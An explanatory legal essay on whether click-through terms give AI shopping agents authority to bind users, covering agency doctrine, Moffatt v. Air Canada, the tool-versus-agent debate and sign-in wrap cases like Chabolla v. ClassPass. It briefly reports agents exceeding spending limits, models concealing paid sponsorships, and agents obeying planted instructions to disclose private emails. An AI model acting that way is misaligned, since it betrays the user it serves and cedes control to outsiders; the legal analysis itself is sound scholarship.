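# Do click-through agreements give AI agents authority to act for their users?

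## What authority means in law, and the three relationships a click can affect

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user by acting on websites, accounts or files. Companies that offer AI agents, here called providers, supply them under standard terms, which a user usually accepts by clicking a button or ticking a box. The AI agent can then buy goods, book travel, fill in forms and open accounts in the user's name. When a transaction goes wrong, the user, the provider and the shop may all rely on the click. Who has to pay depends largely on the law of agency, which courts use to decide when one person's acts bind another.

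Suppose a woman signs up for an AI agent, ticks "I agree", connects her account at an online shop that already holds her card and address, and types, "Reorder the household things we're running low on." That evening the agent places a single order for dishwasher tablets, toilet paper and a year's supply of laundry detergent, when she had only one bottle of detergent in mind.

The scene contains three relationships. The user and the provider have a contract about fees, permitted uses and who bears the loss if the product fails. The user's relationship with the AI agent consists of an eight-word instruction, plus whatever the connected account and the product's settings allow. The user and the shop may have a contract of sale. Whether she owes the shop for a year of detergent depends mainly on what she told the AI agent to do and what she led the shop to believe. Her agreement with the provider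 matters much less, although ticking the box was probably the only thing she did that evening that felt like signing something.

The law-school textbook *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) divides agency law into three relationships, between principal and agent, principal and third party, and agent and third party. The household order has a fourth participant, the provider, which received the click.

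### Actual authority

The standard American account of agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law by a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. Courts rely on it, though it is not a statute. According to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applied the Restatement as the federal common law of agency in a dispute over an unsolicited text message.

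Under section 1.01, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows another that she wants the other to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees. The person who agrees is the agent (called the "legal agent" below to distinguish it from an AI agent) and owes the principal loyalty. Courts judge both parties' consent by how a reasonable person would have understood their words or acts, as Kleinberger explains, and neither party needs to have heard of agency law. What the parties call their relationship also matters little. Franchise contracts often declare that the franchisee is not the franchisor's agent, but a court will treat that statement only as evidence and disregard it if the facts show agency.

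Actual authority is a legal agent's rightful power to bind the principal. Under Section 2.01, an agent has it only if, when acting, the agent actually and reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a teaching text, includes as an exercise the Restatement's case of a photographer whose business manager may endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. A line printed on the back of one cheque says that endorsing it releases all claims against the publisher. The manager believes her job is only to bank cheques, so she has authority to endorse the cheque but not to give up the photographer's claims. According to Kleinberger, this would be true even if she could reasonably have believed otherwise, because she did not. An AI agent that presses "Place order" beneath a paragraph of conditions raises a very similar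 problem.

Principals rarely spell everything out, and section 2.02 allows for that. Express authority covers what the principal told the agent to do. Implied authority covers whatever is necessary or incidental to that task, as a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand it. In Open Casebook's example, a driver told to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account, but not a games console.

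A principal can narrow an agent's implied authority by giving express instructions. If a landowner tells his agent to sell with a quitclaim deed, which passes on whatever title the seller has and promises nothing about it, the agent loses the authority that local custom would have given to sign the usual warranty deed. A principal can also enlarge an agent's authority by staying silent. If the owner of a service station has watched her mechanics give regular customers ten per cent off for years without objecting, she has authorised the discount until she tells them to stop. Both examples are Kleinberger's. A user who sees the same oversized order arrive every month and does nothing about it is in much the same position as the station owner.

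### The courier example

Whether software can hold authority is disputed, so the doctrine is easier to follow with a human assistant. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who, at three in the afternoon, hands an assistant a document that must reach an office about 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The manager says it is urgent and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx overnight for $150. UPS would have cost $100 and the US Postal Service $75.

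The manager never mentioned FedEx or a price, so any authority to spend the $150 has to be implied. The assistant had that authority if the assistant believed the instruction covered this choice and a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have believed it too. Desai and Riedl conclude that the authority likely existed, because the manager gave little direction, the task was urgent and FedEx is a common choice. In that case, the manager must bear the cost and reimburse the assistant if the assistant paid. Later regret doesn't change this, because a principal who leaves wide discretion is bound by reasonable uses of it.

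We can say only "likely" because the example doesn't say whether the cheaper services would also have delivered by nine. The $150 is easy to defend if they couldn't promise that, but if all three services could, the assistant paid double the postal rate and got nothing extra that the manager had asked for. Section 2.02 requires a legal agent to read instructions in light of the duty of loyalty, and the Restatement's commentary bars an agent from exploiting gaps in them for the agent's own benefit, so choosing FedEx to collect reward points would be very hard to defend.

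A spending cap changes the analysis. In an earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) have the principal say that the assistant may spend up to $100 and that the document must arrive by ten. UPS now costs $95 and the Postal Service still costs $75. An assistant who picks UPS is probably within authority despite the extra $20, since the price is under the cap and the post has lately been unreliable. An assistant who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and owes the principal the $50 difference. Reasonable belief still governs the choice between options under the cap, but the assistant can't reasonably believe it may spend more than the cap allows.

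That $50 remedy works only if the agent has money. Software has none, so if an AI agent overspends by $50, the user, the provider or the courier company has to bear the loss.

Desai and Riedl also run the original instruction through an AI agent. The user gets a message that the document has gone by FedEx for $150, and wonders why. The agent might explain that the request sounded urgent and set no price limit. They suggest that the system give this explanation before it acts, while the user can still add a limit. They are wary of using such explanations to settle liability, because the reasons a language model gives may not match how it reached its choice.

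The detergent order is harder to defend than the courier. "Running low" conveys a wish to restock but gives no budget or quantity, so a person sent to buy more would look at what the household normally buys. A year's supply might be a fair reading of the request if the account showed a bulk purchase every January, but probably not if it showed a bottle a month.

### What the shop was led to believe

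An agent can bind the principal even when acting outside actual authority. Kleinberger distinguishes the right to bind, which only the principal can give, from the power to bind, which can exist without that right. For example, a service station owner promotes an employee to general manager but tells him to leave ordering stock to her. He orders batteries anyway. Because service station managers ordinarily place such orders, the owner has to pay the supplier, and her complaint is against the manager.

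Apparent authority exists under section 2.03 when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. In Kleinberger's illustration, a broker has often bid more than $50,000 for an art collector. The collector writes to an auction house that the broker will bid for him, but privately tells the broker to stop at $25,000 an item. The auction house does not know about the new limit, so a higher bid binds the collector. A supposed agent's assurances are not enough on their own. If a salesman with forged brochures takes a customer's deposit for burial insurance, the insurer whose name he used owes the customer nothing, because it did nothing to make the customer believe he was its agent.

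A private spending limit typed into an AI agent is like the collector's $25,000, because the shop cannot see it. But the household order fits section 2.03 awkwardly, because the shop received it through the user's own login, with her card and her address. Unless something marked the order as coming from an AI agent, the shop believed that she was buying, not that a representative had authority to buy for her. A court might treat the connected account as her representation to the shop, or it might instead use estoppel, which section 2.05 reserves for people who made no such representation. Under that section, someone who carelessly causes another to believe that a transaction is on her account can be liable if the other justifiably relies on that belief to its detriment, for instance by shipping the goods. Estoppel seems the closer fit, since it does not require the shop to have believed that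 an agent was involved.

Actual and apparent authority can also end at different times. Actual authority ends when the agent has notice that the principal has revoked it. Under section 3.11, apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. If the collector had dismissed his broker without telling the auction house, the broker's bids would still have bound him. A user who cancels her subscription with a provider but leaves a shop account connected may run the same risk.

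### Approval after the event

Even if the purchase of the year's supply of detergent was unauthorised and the shop cannot rely on apparent authority or estoppel, the user can still bind herself by ratifying it. Section 4.01 defines ratification as affirming an earlier act so that it takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority. The user can ratify in words, as in Kleinberger's example of a woman who sends a man to buy her a used car and tells him not to buy a foreign one. She hears that he has found a BMW at an excellent price and says she will take it. The user can also ratify by conduct, most often by keeping the benefit of the act once she knows how it came about.

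Ratification depends mainly on what the principal knows. *Ratification*, by Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (its principal drafter), places it among the more demanding forms of consent. Consent given in advance can cover everything an agent does for the principal, without approval of each deal, but consent given afterwards counts only if the principal knows all the material facts and has a specific act in view. DeMott gives the example of *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from the state bar's client protection fund, and the other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking the money. The court refused to find ratification without further inquiry into the facts, since nothing the client had signed for the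 fund gave the payment that effect.

If the user reads the order confirmation, doesn't object and starts using the detergent, she has very probably ratified the purchase. If the order also enrolled her in a monthly delivery plan that she knew nothing about, using the detergent does not by itself ratify the plan. But a court may hold a principal to a ratification she made without knowing all the facts if she knew enough that a reasonable person would have looked further, and an unopened email with the subject line "Your subscription" might be enough. Kleinberger describes ratification as all or nothing, so she could not keep a discount that came with the plan and reject the plan.

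A click at sign-up cannot ratify anything the AI agent does later, because a person can ratify only an act that has already happened and that they know about. At most, the click is consent in advance.

### Two acts that one click can combine

A user can, with one click, both accept a contract with a provider and grant a power to bind her to other people. The click does both if the terms include a sentence authorising the AI agent to transact for her and if the click is valid assent, which courts judge largely from the design of the screen. But the two acts have different legal consequences. "The agency relationship itself is not a contract," as Kleinberger puts it. It needs no payment or bargain, and any contract between principal and agent is additional to it. Under section 3.10, the principal can withdraw actual authority whatever the two have agreed, though doing so may breach their contract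 and make the principal liable for damages.

The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes model rules on AI shopping assistants that make a similar distinction without starting from agency law. The rules distinguish Contract I, between the consumer and the assistant's supplier, from Contract II, between the consumer and the business they buy from. One article limits when the assistant's unexpected acts count as the consumer's own, so a consumer who has validly accepted Contract I may still have a defence to a claim under Contract II.

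The provider's terms are of limited use to the shop. Suppose the user promises in them to take responsibility for everything the AI agent does. She makes that promise to the provider, and a shop that has never seen the terms cannot say they led it to believe the agent had authority, so they do not help it prove apparent authority. They might help it prove actual authority, which does not depend on what the third party knew. In another of Kleinberger's examples, a coal seller learns only after a broker has gone out of business that the broker was buying for a power company. The seller can still hold the power company to the contract by proving that the broker had authority all along. A shop could try to use the user's acceptance of the terms in the same way, but it would have to deal with the instruction she typed afterwards. A principal's later communication normally overrides an earlier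 one, and "running low" does not suggest that a household needs a year's supply of detergent.

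## Is an AI agent a legal agent or a tool? Moffatt v. Air Canada and DeMott's article

The courier example puts an AI agent in the place of a human assistant to work out what authority it had. Many lawyers would object to this substitution because they see an AI agent as a tool. For them, an order placed through it is the user's own, as if she had pressed the button herself. Others would treat it as a legal agent, or something close to one, once it makes decisions that its user has not made. The two groups usually agree on who pays, but they can disagree when an AI agent breaks a limit that its user set.

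### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, passenger Jake Moffatt claimed a partial refund of C$880. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims made after travel.

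Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day for $794.98 and, on 16 November, a ticket home for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had mentioned claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and spent months writing to the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot's reply contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the airline still did not pay.

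Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. He wrote that the chatbot is just part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

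The "separate legal entity" was Rivers's reading of the airline's argument. But that argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a legal agent. Agency law exists largely to hold principals responsible for what their representatives do within their authority. If a telephone clerk had given Moffatt the same wrong advice, Air Canada would very probably have been liable.

Rivers decided the case under the law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed the duty because it was a service provider and Moffatt was a consumer. On carelessness and reliance, Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. It also cited its tariff, the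 contract terms for its flights, but did not file the relevant part, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence. The case therefore leaves open whether the right terms could have protected the airline.

The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The arithmetic seems to have gone slightly wrong: the fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of $670.88.)

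*Moffatt* is weak precedent. In a message to an academic mailing list with the title *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The case also concerned a company's own chatbot giving a customer bad information. The chatbot bought nothing and broke no spending limit, so the tribunal did not need to consider what authority the chatbot had.

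### DeMott's case for the tool view

DeMott reaches a similar position through agency doctrine in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), whose argument Mik (2026) sets out in a mostly admiring review, *A Warning on Agentic AI*. DeMott calls agentic AI an "instrumentality" that a developer creates and a user deploys, and regards it as the legal agent of neither. Agency is a relationship between two persons that involves consent, control and a duty of loyalty, and an AI agent is not a person and has no legal capacity. On this view, an AI agent's independence and complexity make no legal difference, even if it runs for hours without supervision.

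Whether an AI agent can be a legal agent depends mostly on whether it is a legal person. Courts judge consent by outward words and acts, and an AI agent can easily produce the words "I'll take care of it". Control need not be a great obstacle either, since the user gives the instructions and can usually stop the task. But a promise can bind only a person who can owe what was promised. Even if a provider trains software to put the user's interests first, the software owes the user no duty of loyalty that a court could enforce against it.

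Mik adds that personhood comes from a decision of the legislature, not from computing power. She also reasons that because legal agents are liable for losses they cause, an agent must have assets of its own. That seems too strict a condition for agency, since a penniless assistant can be a legal agent, even if a principal who sues him will have trouble collecting.

The Restatement takes the same position in a comment to section 1.04: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law, but has two reservations about the comment: it cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship on the other side, and the words "at present" suggest that better technology could lead to a different rule.

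That second reservation is central to the dispute. In 2006 DeMott compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt considers such descriptions outdated because AI systems can now withhold information and deceive people. He is plainly right if the comparison was about what software can do, but if it was about who can owe a duty or be sued, even a far more capable machine has the same legal status as a fax machine until a legislature or court changes that.

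Others share DeMott's view. *Agency Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a handbook on private law, calls the "AI agency problem" overstated and proposes resolving many questions of contract and liability by treating AI systems as instrumentalities of the people or companies behind them. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over access to a website, the Ninth Circuit treated an AI agent as a tool, not a person.

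### What DeMott would keep, and Mik's objections

DeMott would still use parts of agency law. She suggests that apparent agency and apparent authority could supply "anchor points for liability" when people hold out a "non-person tool" in their dealings with others. Apparent agency covers someone who reasonably appears to be an agent but is not one. A customer can't see what instructions a company gave its software or tell whether the software is working properly. The company's private instructions would then not protect it, just as the art collector's secret $25,000 limit did not protect him.

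Mik thinks this may be redundant, because if the software is a tool, its user is liable even without apparent authority. She also doubts that the doctrine fits. Apparent authority depends on a third party's belief about an agent, so the third party has to perceive two entities, one acting for the other. A customer dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks she is dealing with Amazon, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* saw only an airline and its website. The doctrine fits even less well if the software works unseen or if two AI agents deal with each other.

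Her examples are mostly of companies' bots, though, and a consumer's AI agent may present itself differently. If it orders through the user's login, the shop sees only the user, and Mik's objection holds. If it contacts the shop as software buying for a named customer, the shop sees two entities, regardless of the software's legal status.

Agency law treats a principal as knowing what her agent knows, if it is material to the agent's duties. DeMott warns that this rule of imputed knowledge could have awkward results if the law recognised AI systems as agents, since a company might be taken to know everything material that its software had processed or inferred. But she adds that the rule could "simplify litigation", because the other side would have less need to find out what went on inside an opaque system.

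Mik is wary of applying the doctrine to AI because it was made for knowledge in human brains, and what a model holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is difficult to extract. People can also argue endlessly over whether software knows anything. Kolt, on the other side of the debate, similarly notes that finding out what an AI agent "knows" is an open scientific question, which complicates a duty to tell the user material facts, even if that duty sounds reasonable.

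The objection is stronger for some facts than for others. Suppose the web page for the year's supply of detergent stated that the shop would not take back bulk orders, and the AI agent loaded the page but the user never saw it. Someone could confirm from a log that the text was among the software's inputs, without looking inside the model. A fact that the model might have picked up in training, years before the order, would be much harder to attribute to the user.

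### Why some would treat software as an agent

The best-developed case for the agency view came from financial trading. Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, looks at firms whose programs decide what to buy and at what price, sometimes by methods that nobody at the firm can follow even afterwards. The tool theory assumes that a program directly carries out its owner's will, which Scholz argues is untrue of these programs. Scholz argues that the theory therefore leaves only a tenuous case for enforcing their contracts, because contract law looks for the parties' intent and no person at the firm formed any intent about the particular trade.

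Scholz divides software by the job it does. A "mere tool", such as a calculator used to work out a bid, is not responsible for making independent decisions that change its owner's legal relations. A "servant" has an objective to achieve within certain parameters and works with details that its owner does not understand. When an algorithm does the work of a human negotiator, Scholz would call it a "constructive agent" and say that the company had authorised or ratified the contract. She aims to bind companies more securely, and so give them a reason to watch what their algorithms do.

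Scholz finds some judicial support in *Don Ray Drive-A-Way v. Skinner* (1992), in which a federal district court saw an algorithm that weighed various factors to set a haulage company's safety rating as more than a mere tool. This support is weak because the dispute concerned whether the government had to disclose the algorithm under freedom-of-information law. Her argument also may not extend to consumers, since she presents it on the Oxford Law Blogs (2018) as one about business-to-business transactions. A trading firm that hires analysts to build an algorithm has taken on its risks much more deliberately than a woman who asks for more detergent.

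Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, went further and argued for legal personhood. If a legislature granted it, DeMott's main objection would no longer apply. But their theory does not depend on personhood, since Chopra, in *The Law of Artificial Agents*, describes the aim as a theory of legal agency "with or without legal personality". *The Phantom Agent* takes a similar view, treating AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable human principals.

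Drawing on Chopra and White, Kolt suggests that one might reconcile the two camps by treating agency as a spectrum, with the case for applying agency doctrine growing stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. This is attractive in theory, but it would be hard on shops. A shop needs to know whether it has a customer when it accepts an order, and it can't tell how much the software decided for itself.

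Kolt's main use of agency law does not depend on whether an AI agent can be a legal agent. He treats the law as an "analytic lens" for finding where AI agents are likely to go wrong. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't name a platform or say what the AI agent may sell, to whom, or by what methods. A human agent given such a vague instruction must sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. Desai and Riedl use the doctrine in much the same way, as a list of harms to avoid, while insisting that AI agents are fundamentally software.

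### Providers as hidden principals

Both camps tend to treat an AI agent as if it had one principal. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that it has at least two. The companies that design, build and market AI agents keep extensive influence over what the software does even while it is supposedly acting for the user, and the user doesn't see most of that influence. Lee calls these companies shadow principals. She thinks agency law currently lacks adequate tools for dealing with them, and that lawyers should rework the tools it has rather than abandon the field.

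The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives an example that closely fits the household order. A developer can configure a shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue with it, through instructions the user never sees. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites tests of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. If the user received a year of detergent because of a commission, it seems odd to call the order simply hers. It would be just as odd to call the AI agent her disloyal servant, since the developer chose the configuration and took the commission.

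An earlier position paper on the same theme, *Agents Aren’t Agents*, lists four misconceptions about AI agents and agency law. The first is that an AI agent is its user's legal agent, when it is not a legal person and the party that deploys it has the legal role. The second is that it is more loyal than a human because it has no self-interest, although trainers, hosts, providers and users all impose rules on it. The third is that applying agency law would make it loyal, but liability can't deter a model. The fourth is that it owes its user the duties a human agent would. A contract can modify those duties, and providers often use their terms to narrow the user's remedies, for example with arbitration clauses and liability caps.

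DeMott's article proposes looking for the legal agent among companies. In its hypothetical example, a literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. LitAI is the author's legal agent and would have to take full responsibility for what its software did. The software could not be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and must put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. Software has nothing to pay with, and its developer's instructions override the user's.

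This works well for LitAI, which has agreed to represent someone. It is harder to apply to a provider that sells access to a general-purpose AI agent and knows nothing about the detergent. To call the provider a legal agent, a court would need some sign that it agreed to act for this user and under her control, and the provider's terms may deny that. The court would treat the denial only as evidence, as courts do with franchises, but a cap on damages is harder to avoid.

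### One bicycle, two results

Suppose a man tells his AI agent, "Buy my daughter a bicycle, $400 at most." The AI agent finds a shop he has never used, identifies itself in the order as software buying for him, and pays $900 with his card. The shop builds the bicycle to order and won't take it back.

If the software is a tool, the order is the user's own. The $400 limit was a setting on his equipment, and the shop never saw it. On this view, "authority" is only shorthand for the law's decision to attribute the order to him, so he owes $900 even though he never authorised more than $400. Statutes on electronic agents, which let automated systems form contracts without a human watching, support the same result. He could plead mistake, but that defence mainly helps when the other side knew or should have known of the error, and a $900 bicycle order is too ordinary to make the shop suspect one.

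If the software is the man's legal agent, the $400 limit matters because the software had no actual authority to spend more. Apparent authority has to rest on something the man did, and the software's message that it was buying for him counts for no more than the burial-insurance salesman's forged brochures. The shop could reply that he supplied the card and set the software running, which a court might accept as a representation that it had authority. The shop could also argue estoppel, since it built the bicycle in reliance on the order. If both arguments fail, he owes nothing unless he ratifies the purchase by letting his daughter keep the bicycle once he knows what it cost.

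The shop would then be worse off than if it had dealt with a human. A person who claims authority he lacks is ordinarily liable to the other side for the loss, but an AI agent has no money, so the shop is left with a bicycle it can't easily sell. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who objects more generally that agency law stops being useful just when AI systems escape their users' control, because it presumes that the system itself can bear responsibility. If the provider were the legal agent, there would at least be someone to pay. The provider would owe the man the $500 overspend if he were bound to the shop, and would be liable to the shop if he were not.

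The two views give different results only when the AI agent has broken a limit and the user has done little or nothing to make the shop trust it. If the bicycle had cost $380, the man would have owed the money on either view. If the order had come through his own account at a shop that held his card, the agency view would probably have bound him too, through apparent authority or estoppel. American law hasn't settled the matter, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's post *Agentic AI Part II* acknowledges, but under existing legal authority the man should expect to pay.

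The tool view has its own difficulty when someone else gets control of the software. Outsiders can plant instructions in a web page or message that an AI agent reads. Cheong and colleagues describe a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, with contents including bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner framed a request as urgent. If a planted instruction had caused the $900 order, then under a strict tool view the man would still have to pay. Yet hardly anyone would hold him to an order that a thief placed from his stolen phone. The tool view therefore needs a test for when a tool's output counts as its user's act. The obvious candidates are what the user told the tool to do and what he led the shop to believe, both of which already matter in agency law.

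## What a click proves: Chabolla v. ClassPass and the cases before it

The man who owes $900 for a bicycle will probably try to recover the extra $500 from the provider. The provider will probably answer that he accepted its terms, which cap its liability and send disputes to arbitration, a private process without a judge or jury. American courts have often had to decide whether a user accepted such terms. Typically, a customer sues, the company asks the court to send the case to arbitration, and the customer replies that she never agreed to arbitrate. The company then has to prove under ordinary state contract law that she did.

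### Notice and agreement

Courts sort online terms by how the user accepts them. With clickwrap, the user ticks a box or presses a button marked "I agree", and courts routinely enforce the terms. Scrollwrap also makes the user scroll through the text first. Browsewrap treats merely using the site as acceptance, and courts mostly refuse to enforce it against consumers. Most of the hard cases involve sign-in wrap, which falls between clickwrap and browsewrap. The user presses a button such as "Continue" or "Register" near a notice that clicking means accepting the linked terms.

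The test that courts now apply took shape in *Specht v. Netscape Commc'ns Corp.* (2002), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Netscape's website invited visitors to download a free program, SmartDownload, by pressing a button. The only mention of licence terms was below the button, and visitors had to scroll down to see it. Users later sued, alleging that the program reported their downloads to Netscape, and Netscape invoked the arbitration clause in the licence. The court held that the users had not agreed to the clause, because a reasonably prudent user would not have known that the terms existed. The court said that forming a contract required reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and an unambiguous act of agreement.

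To apply both requirements, a court considers what a reasonable user would have seen and how a reasonable observer would have understood the actual user's click, so the company does not have to prove that she read anything.

Uber passed the test in the Second Circuit's *Meyer v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017). Spencer Meyer registered on his phone, took ten rides and then sued over alleged price-fixing. On the last sign-up screen, he had entered his card details and pressed "REGISTER". A line of small, dark print below the button stated that by creating an account he agreed to the terms of service, which were linked in blue, underlined capitals. The screen was uncluttered, and he could see all of it without scrolling. The court held that he had agreed to the terms, although he did not recall seeing the link. The notice used the word "creating" while the button used "register", but the court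 did not think this mattered because the notice was so close to the button.

In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered screens that failed on both counts. A marketing company ran websites that offered gift cards and free samples in return for contact details. A line in tiny grey type above a large green "continue" button read, "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions". The link to the terms was underlined but the same grey as the rest of the line. The court called this "the antithesis of conspicuous". The line also didn't explain that pressing the button would count as agreement, and the court wrote that merely clicking a button "does not signify a user's agreement to anything". The company could easily have fixed the second defect by adding that anyone who clicked "continue" agreed to the terms.

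### Chabolla v. ClassPass, screen by screen

In January 2020 Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription from ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. It cost $39 for the first month and $79 a month after that. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed California's gyms, then started again about a year later. She sued under California's automatic renewal law and other consumer statutes, and ClassPass asked for arbitration. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc.* (2025) depended on the four web pages she had gone through to subscribe.

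| Page | What she entered | Notice of the terms | Button she pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing page | Her choice of plan | None | "Continue" |
| Screen 1 | Email address | Clicking "Continue" or the Facebook button means "I agree to the Terms of Use"; placed below both buttons | "Continue" |
| Screen 2 | Name | "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use"; placed above the button | "Continue" |
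| Screen 3 | Card details | "I agree to the Terms of Use"; placed above the button, after a question about gift cards | "Redeem now" |

The judges ruled two to one that there was no agreement. The notice on Screen 1 was worded correctly but badly placed. It was below a separate button for signing up with Facebook, so someone who had typed an email address would probably press "Continue" without reading further. It was also in the smallest type on the page, in grey with blue links.

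The notices on Screens 2 and 3 were better placed, but the majority did not decide whether the placement was good enough, because the wording failed anyway. Screen 2 referred to "signing up" but had no button with that label, so the user had to guess that giving her name and pressing "Continue" counted as signing up. Screen 3 used the words "I agree" without explaining which action expressed agreement. Because a question about gift cards appeared just above, "Redeem now" could have meant redeeming one. The majority rejected ClassPass's argument that the whole sequence made its meaning obvious, writing that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one".

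Judge Jay Bybee dissented and would have found agreement on each of the three screens. He pointed out that the notice on screen 1 was directly below the buttons and in the same box, on a page of only 107 words. The Ninth Circuit had recently accepted similar layouts from Ticketmaster and an online running shop. He conceded that the wording of screen 2 could have been clearer, but a user had to move past the notice to reach the button. By screen 3, Chabolla had supplied her email address, name and card number, and only the purchase remained. Bybee did not believe that a reasonable internet user in the 2020s, who sees terms of use everywhere, would have missed the notices.

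The dissent seems to have the better argument about combining the screens. The majority is right that a user cannot agree on screen 1 to a notice she will first see on screen 2, but Chabolla had already passed the two earlier notices by the time she pressed "Redeem now". The result therefore depends heavily on the majority's view that she would not have noticed the line on screen 1, the only one that explained what a click meant. Neither opinion cites any evidence of what people notice on such pages. The decision is also hard to reconcile with *Meyer*. Both courts applied California law, but the *Meyer* court treated Uber's mismatch between "creating" and "register" as harmless, while the *Chabolla* majority treated ClassPass's mismatch between "signing up" and "Continue" as fatal.

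### Later decisions

Bybee predicted that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results", and later cases have largely proved him right. Less than seven weeks after his prediction, the Ninth Circuit rejected another company's sign-up screens in *Godun v. Justanswer LLC* (2025). According to the law firm Kilpatrick, the court held that underlining a link did not mark it clearly enough without a contrasting colour, and that even a ticked box next to the words "I agree to the Terms of Service" was not enough. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* reports that one judge wrote separately to urge a "more sensical approach". Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* reports that the Ninth Circuit has also refused to send a data-breach suit against the lending platform LendingTree to arbitration because of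 its website's design.

Other decisions have favoured the websites. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (2025) contrasts *Chabolla* and *Godun* with *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream*, in which the Fourth Circuit held a streaming service's subscribers to its terms. In April 2026, ClassPass itself won *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, a dispute before a federal trial judge in California over credits that customers could not redeem. The judge distinguished *Chabolla* partly because one of the screens was headed "Sign up" and because Blackburn had created an account by logging in with Facebook.

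*Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) sharply criticises the ruling. It notes that the notice referred to "sign up with Facebook" while the button said "continue with Facebook", the sort of mismatch that had defeated ClassPass a year earlier, and that the judge did not cite *Godun*. These criticisms are fair, but the Facebook login distinguishes the case from *Chabolla* better than the blog allows. Blackburn pressed the Facebook button, which was just above the notice, whereas the notice in *Chabolla* was too far from the button that an email user would press.

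AI companies have lost on this ground too. In August 2026 a federal court in California held in *Skaggs v. X.ai* that the terms for the chatbot Grok had not become a contract. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* calls the defects "easily avoidable", which is probably right. In *White v. PayPal*, a checkbox and a button labelled "Agree" were enough to bind two of the plaintiffs, according to the same blog's *If You Don't Keep Good Records*. A provider that copies that design and keeps proof of what each user saw can be fairly confident that courts will treat its terms as accepted.

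### Unread terms and the limits on them

A user who has validly accepted terms is usually bound by them even if she can prove that she never opened them. Courts have long refused to release people from contracts they signed without reading. *Specht* repeats this rule and its exception for a document that does not look like a contract and whose terms nobody pointed out. In *Meyer*, the Second Circuit accepted that many users will not bother to read the terms, but called that "the choice the user makes". The rule is practical because the provider can see that a user clicked but not whether she read the terms, and because customers would do better not to read if terms bound only those who had.

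In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the American contracts scholar Karl Llewellyn gave an influential account of what such a customer agrees to. In his view, she specifically agrees to the few points the parties discussed and to the general type of transaction. She gives only a "blanket assent" to the rest of the form. This assent covers only terms that are not unreasonable and do not undercut the points discussed.

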